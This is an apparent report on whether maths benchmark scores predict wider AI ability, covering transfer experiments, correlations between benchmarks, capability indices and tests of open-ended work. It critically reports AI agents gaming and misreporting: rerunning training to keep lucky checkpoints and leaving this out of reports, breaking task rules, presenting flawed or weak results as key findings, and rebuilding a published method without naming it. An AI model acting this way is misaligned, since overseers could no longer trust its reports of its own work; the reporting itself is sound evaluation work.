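The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 35 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Most of the tested models are from the Qwen family, whose pretraining seems to have included a lot of maths and perhaps some of the test questions. A model that learned less maths in pretraining could respond differently, as Gemma did.

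The training runs were also short. Huan and colleagues trained for 140 steps and Cheng and colleagues for 200, whereas DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model for 10,400. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains in maths and gains elsewhere widened during training before levelling off, so a short run may make skill in maths appear to transfer better than it would after a long one.

Nearly all the "other tasks" are benchmarks with checkable answers. They are suitable for testing claim 4 but provide little evidence about claim 5, which concerns open-ended work. Yin and colleagues, however, included open-ended conversation, judged by another language model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with checkable answers, and another on ordinary chat requests, for which a model of human preferences supplied the rewards.

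| Test | Original | Trained on maths | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Maths training helped with conversation, but chat training helped twice as much and produced almost the same scores in maths and coding. Two models with nearly equal maths scores can therefore differ greatly in open-ended conversation. An automated judge may reward style as well as substance, although on a similar test the difference remained after adjusting for length and formatting.

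Developers of finished models rarely train them on maths alone, and adding a small amount of other material can change the result. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 maths problems, Qwen scored 30.2% on a set of programming contest questions, compared with 23.6% after training on maths alone.

### What to ask about a model's training

Before taking a maths score as a sign of wider ability, a reader should try to find out:

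- **What else did the developer train the model on?** If the training also covered code, science and law, the model may well be good at all of them. The evidence for that is its scores in those subjects, because the maths score would look the same without the extra training.
- **How did the model learn its maths?** Reinforcement learning, or practice on the model's own solutions, is less likely to have damaged other abilities than imitation of another model. Short solutions are a particular warning sign.
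- **What happened to the other scores during maths training?** Results from just before and just after that stage are the most useful, and should be in percentage points. If a starting score is below the level of guessing, much of the gain may come from learning the answer format.
- **How close is the task to maths?** Programming improved in most of these experiments, though not on every test. Results for law, medicine and finance were poorer.
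- **Does the task need long reasoning or a brief, exact reply?** Training on long maths solutions can improve the former and spoil the latter, so a model that will issue commands to other software needs a separate test of that.

Many developers publish too little to answer these questions. In that case, a short trial on the task itself will be more informative than the maths score.

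## Reading the correlations between benchmarks

Models with high maths scores usually score well on other tests too. This correlation doesn't show why the scores rise together across models, though people often treat it as evidence for claim 4, that a model with high maths scores can handle other reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

Epoch AI measured how closely benchmarks agree using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about 75% of the time. For tests in the same category, the figure is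 only slightly higher, at about 80%.

Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time, so the median across pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any single pair.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, influenced performance on all of them. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a general factor, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

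The pattern has held up well. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Estimates of g from sets of tests designed independently by different psychologists correlate at more than 0.95, and g predicts how people do at school and at work.

Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate just because each draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them. Another theory is that abilities help one another to develop, as when a child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to learn history. On either view, g is a useful summary of a person's scores but doesn't cause them.

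### How principal component analysis works

Researchers often look for a general factor with principal component analysis. Suppose each model is a point on a graph, with its maths score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If the scores are correlated, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. The same calculation works with any number of tests.

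Studies usually report the share of the total variance that the first component explains. Suppose K tests are all on the same scale, each with a variance of 1, so that the total variance is K. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r, the first component gives every test equal weight and has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r. Its share is therefore:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Krakauer compared eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and tests of coding and common sense. All 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.82, the first principal component would explain (1 + 7 × 0.82) / 8, or 84%, of the variance in standardized scores, compared with 12.5% if the tests were unrelated.

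The share also depends on the number of tests. With a correlation of 0.5 between tests, the share is 62.5% for four tests and 51% for forty. A study of a few benchmarks therefore tends to report a larger general factor than a study of many, even when the benchmarks are equally correlated.

### What factor studies of language models have found

Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they described as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance.

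The two results conflict less than they seem to. Statisticians can often describe the same correlations either as several correlated factors or as one general factor with narrower ones beneath it, and 29 models is a small sample for choosing between these descriptions. Ilić and Gignac also preferred to call their factor achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge and skill, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new kinds of problem. Their general factor is therefore better evidence for claim 4 than for claim 3.

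Krakauer used 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 to examine whether the general factor changes over time. Many scores were missing, so the comparison over time uses the 22 models with results on all four of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
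| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer explains the fall from 92% to 64% as a result of specialisation. In 2023 most developers were improving their models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. Later some concentrated on long reasoning, code or tool use, so their models' strengths diverged.

The last row is weak evidence, and Krakauer warns that four models are too few for a statistical test. Even if the four tests were unrelated, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average with only four models, because so few points always lie close to some line or plane. Scores were also nearing the maximum, with GPT-4o already at 93% on GSM8K. When most models are near the top of a test, the small remaining differences are largely noise, so correlations fall even if the models' abilities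 haven't diverged. The drop from 92% to 80% is better supported, though it is still based on 15 models.

The percentages are mostly higher for models than for people, but this doesn't show that models have a more unified intelligence. A sample that runs from the weak models of 2019 to the leading ones of 2025 is like a group of toddlers and adults who take the same tests. Almost any two tests would correlate strongly in a group like that.

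### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension accounts for most of the variation, a single number for each model should predict its benchmark scores fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to be such a number. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test because both are supposed to measure a broad ability that is useful for many tasks.

The formula appears in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*:

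predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If D is 150 and α is 0.1, a model with a C of 160 should score 73% and one with a C of 170 should score 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. The models needn't all have been scored on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to link them.

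A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, because Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025. The scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, a lead of 3 points equals between two and three months of progress.

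The index reduces the damage from a single compromised test, but Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can still optimise for the tests that go into it, as they can for any benchmark. There is some evidence that developers who release open models do so more aggressively. Because the index also depends on which tests are chosen, a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very capable in its own field. A high place on the index also doesn't guarantee good open-ended work, as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found for the two models at the top.

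### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which a single number would predict benchmark scores this well.

In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything.

In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want a model that can do maths, write code and answer medical questions, so developers pay to improve all of these at the same time.

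AI has looked like each of these worlds at different times. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained on fairly unselected web text and beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Anyone relying on claim 4 needs to know which world is closer to the truth. Suppose a company wants a model to turn written knitting patterns into charts, a task with checkable answers that probably no developer has worked on. In the deep world, a record maths score is a good reason to expect success. In the contingent world, the score doesn't help predict how the model will do on this task, though it does predict results in popular subjects such as programming, because developers have worked on those too.

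### Why correlations can't settle it

A small calculation shows how the two worlds produce the same figures. In the deep world, let a single ability have a variance of 4 across models, and let each test add independent noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is the variance they share divided by the total variance of each:

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

In the contingent world, two skills are unrelated, but developers improve them in step every year. This shared progress over time has a variance of 4, and each skill also varies independently around the trend with a variance of 1. The correlation is again 0.8, and it comes entirely from both skills improving over time. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies in the same way, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

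Comparing models of the same date removes the trend. The correlation among such models is zero in this version of the contingent world, but positive in the deep world as long as some of them are more able than others. Epoch AI warns that its correlations are higher for benchmarks whose scores cover a long period. One of its benchmarks has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) through Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

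Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below it. The analysis covered the 19 models with scores on five tests, the earlier four plus GPQA Diamond. The time trend explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the test. With the trend removed, the average correlation between tests was still 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%.

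This counts against the simplest contingent explanation, in which only the date connects the scores. It doesn't rule out an explanation that also includes budget. Models of the same date differ in how much their developers spent on them, and a developer with more money can pay for better maths and better code at once, even if the two skills have nothing to do with each other. If the date and the budget each contribute 2 of the shared variance of 4, the overall correlation is still 0.8. Among models of the same date it is 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67, which is close to what Krakauer found.

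The same problem affects estimates of test-specific preparation based on correlations. In the model S = G + P, a correlation of 0.73 between two tests would imply that the variance of preparation, v, is about 0.37, which would be a fairly mild discount. But this estimate assumes that only general ability connects the two scores. Shared progress and big budgets also connect them, so the real v could be a good deal larger.

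Goodhart expected correlations to break down once people relied on them. This is most likely to happen between something developers target and something they don't. Most well-known benchmarks are targets, so their continued agreement after years of pressure is weak evidence against such a breakdown.

Epoch AI suggests a better test: finding an uncontaminated benchmark for something unusual and seeing whether its scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data they haven't seen. There is probably also a selection effect, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly get the most attention. Training experiments address the question more directly. In these, maths training helps more reliably with code than with law or medicine, and such mixed results suggest something between the two worlds.

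### What is left after the general factor

Differences between models that the general factor can't explain are also evidence. They would be noise if there were only one ability, but if developers train for abilities separately, these differences should show which abilities each developer worked on.

Krakauer found that after removing the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the first component in effect subtracts each model's overall level, so a model that is above its own level on some tests has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4. Krakauer takes such negative correlations as a sign of trade-offs, in which a gain on one kind of task comes at the expense of another, but the average is not evidence of this.

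Within the remainder, MATH scores moved with GPQA Diamond scores, and GSM8K scores with HumanEval scores, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond moved in opposite directions. MATH, the harder maths test, was therefore more like a science test than like GSM8K, the easier one. With 19 models, this is only a hint of a second dimension, and a comparison with randomly shuffled scores did not confirm one.

Epoch AI did the same kind of analysis on a larger set of scores, the ones behind its index. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive and fairly similar. GPQA Diamond had a weight of 0.30, a mock AIME 0.28, the software test SWE-bench Verified 0.23 and FrontierMath Tier 4 0.19.

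The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model carries out tasks as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to two tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. To the analyst, it first seemed to represent being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at maths. A colleague looked at the same table and said, "it's Claude", which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

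This fits the contingent explanation of the correlations fairly well. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at that without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. If a single deep ability lay behind both skills, it would have raised their maths performance too.

Epoch AI rightly calls the evidence weak. The component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Many scores were missing, and the analyst filled the gaps using the most similar models, which could strengthen similarities that were already there. The finding is also compatible with a mostly deep world in which developers make small adjustments. Epoch AI gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries. They would have less reason to buy this data if improving one ability improved them all. Even this isn't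 decisive, because training on specialised data might also improve a wide range of other abilities.

### Maths and software scores in 2026

Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its index for maths and for software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the tests in that subject. A model that scores 160 for maths and 155 overall does as well on maths tests as a typical model that scores 160 overall.

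Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that the Claudiness pattern had partly persisted. Most generations of Claude models, including recent ones, did better on software than their general index would predict. Claude models had also done worse on maths, but that gap was narrowing, and the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general index.

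Anthropic may have begun to put more work into maths, which would explain the narrowing, but outsiders can't see how the company divided its effort.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, scores higher in maths than in software. Its maths index of 170 is six points above its software index, which equals about five months of progress at the recent pace. Its overall index is 166, which is two points above Claude Fable 5.1's and four above GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Fable 5.1 leads by three points on software.

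These gaps are small compared with the differences between generations. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, has an overall index of about 143. Someone who assumed Astra's software score matched its 170 for maths would be off by six points, but would be right that Astra is far better at software than o1. So for subjects that developers care about, a maths score is a good guide to a model's generation but not to which of the current leading models is best. A three-point lead could also be due to measurement error, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual models are often about three points wide.

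Epoch AI scales the maths and software indices to rise at the same overall rate as the general index, so they would look much the same even if models had improved twice as fast at maths as at software. The indices also compare models only with each other, so Claude "underperformed" at maths relative to other language models, not to people.

### How much of the general factor is size

Two statistical studies of what the general factor consists of both link it to a model's number of parameters. They use results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

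Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on six benchmarks, including the hardest level of MATH. They compared several structures, such as six unrelated abilities or a single shared one, and preferred one with a general factor that affects every question plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor held up when they repeated the analysis on different samples of questions.

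The general factor was closely tied to model size. A model with ten times as many parameters scored roughly one standard deviation higher on it, and this relationship was very stable. The factor specific to MATH hardly changed with size and depended much more on the model's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also improve one ability while weakening another. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format did far better on the factor specific to an instruction-following test, but worse on the factor specific to a test of reasoning about long stories.

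A MATH score therefore reflects at least two things, general ability and training specific to maths. One model can reach 60% because it is large and generally able, and another because it was fine-tuned for maths. Only the first model's score is a reason to expect good results elsewhere.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated each model's general factor after allowing for size, fine-tuning and who had submitted it, and compared the new ranking with the published one. The two rankings agreed fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which the highest places go disproportionately to models that also benefited from luck or preparation.

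The leaderboard is an unusual sample of models, so the result may be less pronounced elsewhere. Anyone could submit a model, and many entries are modified or merged versions of a few originals, so the 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. Models tuned for the ranking were probably also more common there than among the main commercial models.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Psychologists' methods assume that test scores depend on hidden abilities and measurement error. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so these methods don't account for one, and when researchers apply them to language models, the effect of size looks like a general ability. In Kearns's alternative, size influences several separate abilities,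 which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared in this version, which also predicted results on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that uses the principal components of models' benchmark scores in place of their size.

Size may be the reason that a model is good at many things, in which case general competence is real and the general factor measures a useful difference between large and small models. An effect of size is consistent with both the deep and contingent worlds. A larger model might have more of a single ability, or it might learn more of each of the thousand separate things in its training data.

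Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from mixing large models with small ones and new models with old ones. Someone choosing between two models of similar size from the same month should expect a lead in maths to predict much less than a correlation of 0.73 suggests. A small model that scores as well as a large one in maths calls for even more caution. *TinyGSM* trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to 68% on GSM8K, where it matched much larger models, but that score is a poor reason to expect it to match them at science or code.

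## Comparing scores with open-ended work

Correlations between benchmarks are weak evidence for claim 5, that a model can do open-ended work, because almost all benchmarks use questions whose answers a program can mark. In an extreme case, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. A project counts as complete if human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a paid professional's.

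Most maths medallists would probably fail these projects too, since many require design software and visual judgement. A fairer test of claim 5 uses open-ended work in fields where models are already strong, such as data analysis and AI research.

### Grading without an answer key

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends picking tasks that people regularly do at work, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this on his own job in February 2026. AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

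To compare the results with a benchmark:

1. Choose the tasks before finding out which ones models do well. Keep the awkward parts, such as finding the right files or working from a vague request.
2. Write down what an employee's work would need for a manager to accept it, and grade each model's work against that list.
3. Rank the models by their grades and compare the order with the benchmark's. With only six models, two unrelated rankings would have a rank correlation of 0.77 or more about 5% of the time, so a single comparison can mislead.

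Even expert human graders disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the acceptances.

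### Epoch AI's Automation Reports

Epoch AI has since turned Ho's experiment into a regular evaluation, the Epoch Automation Reports. The tasks come from its staff's normal work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models must gather context and use tools, and people grade the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

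*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results for six models on five categories of task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher would have noticed the flaw and run the pilot again.

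Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from when it made a chart, but it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a reason not to use models for grading.

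The table compares the leaders' results with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The October index scores come from Barry and Lee. The score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Month | Model | Index | Epoch AI's work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
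| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

GPT-6 Astra had a clear lead in maths but no advantage on Epoch AI's work tasks in October. In November, two models that roughly tied on the index scored 17 points apart on the work tasks. The index was therefore a poor guide to which leading models would do this work better, although the evaluation covers only a few tasks at one organisation and some of the gap could be due to chance.

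Another test of professional work puts the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, since the two tests involve different work.

### Why 65% is a failed task

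A pupil who gets 65% on a test usually passes, but an employer needs all the essential parts of a job to be right. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). With an 82% chance on each, it will meet all ten about 14% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it needs about a 93% chance on each.

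Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the best agent on AstaBench, a test of scientific research tasks, often completed 60% to 70% of the steps in the hardest projects but finished only 3% of the projects without a mistake. This is similar to what would happen if the steps were independent, although real requirements aren't. An agent that completed each of ten independent steps 70% of the time would finish 2.8% of projects.

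The score also doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the work because, as Hong and colleagues point out, models may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Even a flawed draft can save time. If a task takes an employee eight hours, and checking and repairing the model's draft takes five, the employer saves three hours. But if the employee spends two hours discovering that the experiment was set up wrongly and then has to start again, the task takes ten hours instead of eight.

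Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Models fail every remaining task partly because of this selection, so the result doesn't show that they can't do any of Epoch AI's work.

### Rediscovering a training method

InnovationEval, another Epoch AI evaluation, tests whether a model can carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a way of training language models that beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO,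 a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from breaking the task's rules. After adjusting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that much seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

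Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores, a regressional Goodhart failure. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Later models probably had the paper in their training data, and they still didn't match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 started to build it too, but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

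The comparison sets a high bar in one respect, since people published SDPO because it worked. Many human researchers with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing. The 15% also comes from a single paper, so it isn't a general measure of how close AI is to doing research.

InnovationEval gives a numerical score but leaves open how to improve it. In their "shadow evaluations", which have no such score, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and full internet access.

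The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human researchers who assessed their two papers firmly rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems as the researchers, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

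The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. However, nearly all the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software.

### Choosing between research proposals

Open-ended work also requires people to decide what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

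Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as what research would help when a defence does well on benchmarks but fails against new attacks. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

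Before the discussions and the selection of confident judgements, other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time on the final 92 pairs. The models scored between about 41% and 60%. Fable 5 scored highest, and its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

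With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, and the resulting post is titled *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

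Part of the problem is that when both proposals answered the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answered it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 chose correctly in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs of this kind, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points. The bias looks like a result of training models to follow instructions, and a developer might be able to correct it.

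The test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. In a larger experiment, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to write proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did far worse at matching its concrete approaches. This comparison has the same limitation, because an idea that nobody published could still be a good one.

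### Evidence that the gap is closing

Other tests of judgement have more favourable results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research. On each of eight tasks, a model planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with 2.3 times less computing. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

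TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test how well a model chooses what to study. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

Forecasting requires judgement about uncertain events whose outcomes nobody can look up in advance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Ben Wilson, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. This is good evidence that models can handle more than tidy problems, although each question is clearly worded and has an answer that eventually becomes known. Forecasting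 therefore falls between claims 4 and 5.

Completion rates for freelance work have also risen. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety later measured 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the rate for Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the increase came from better software around the models.

The record of AI forecasts gives some reason to doubt that the remaining gap will last. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most had been too low. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, were among the furthest off. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

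Some of those predictions were about benchmarks, where we would expect rapid gains anyway if the Goodhart argument is right. It is harder to raise revenue than benchmark scores by training on a test. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd calculates that they reached $100 billion by July. Customers evidently find the models useful, but they could be paying mainly for well-defined tasks such as coding, so revenue can't establish claim 5.

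### What explains the gap

Goodhart's law is one of several possible explanations for why models do better on benchmarks than on open-ended work. It applies only if the gap arose because someone was targeting benchmark scores.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). All three also worked on the shadow evaluations. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers probably widens the chasm.

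Two experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 show the contrast. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, agents using the model looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in smaller models, and public benchmarks measured their success. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The same model produced the two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations, where it had no benchmark to measure its progress.

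For claim 5, this is a Goodhart effect. Developers train on checkable tasks, so scores on those tasks rise faster than the broader competence people take the scores to represent. But the models really have become better at checkable tasks, and the effect is no reason to doubt claim 4.

The contrast may also have a simpler cause, which is that an agent with a score can try hundreds of ideas and keep what works, whatever its training. Without a score, it has to judge the ideas itself, and the results on TASTE suggest that models are still poor at this.

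An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, but a job also depends on knowledge such as what the organisation tried last year and what the manager dislikes. A model without this knowledge would do worse at the job even if no developer had ever trained for a test, so this is a problem of construct validity rather than a Goodhart effect. An employer can check how much the missing context matters by giving the model a fuller brief. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow and still produced a cluttered chart, which suggests that more context won't always be enough.

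**Unreliability on long tasks.** Small error rates add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 independent steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. If it could detect every mistake and retry that step once, the figure would rise to 98%. The ability to catch mistakes helps to explain how agents could work for days on the Navier–Stokes problem, where they could eventually check the proof in Lean, while the agents in the shadow evaluations pursued poor ideas to the end.

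Errors would compound even if developers weren't trying to raise benchmark scores, so this isn't a Goodhart effect. But developers can make the problem worse by concentrating on the short questions that benchmarks contain.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. A company may need to reorganise its work and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it can use a model widely. Slow adoption could explain why AI has affected the economy less than its scores would suggest, and this explanation doesn't depend on Goodhart's law. It can't explain the low grades in Epoch AI's evaluation, because the models there had already been given the work and their output wasn't good enough.

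## Designing tests that stay informative when developers aim at them

Some of the gap between benchmark scores and performance on open-ended work comes from how people build benchmarks. Anyone who commissions a new test can avoid the common mistakes and make it harder for developers to raise the score without improving the ability it measures.

### Common faults

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six major conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and initial screening by GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. Experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, then answered a fixed list of questions about each one. They reviewed 46 articles twice, and the two sets of answers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

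| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
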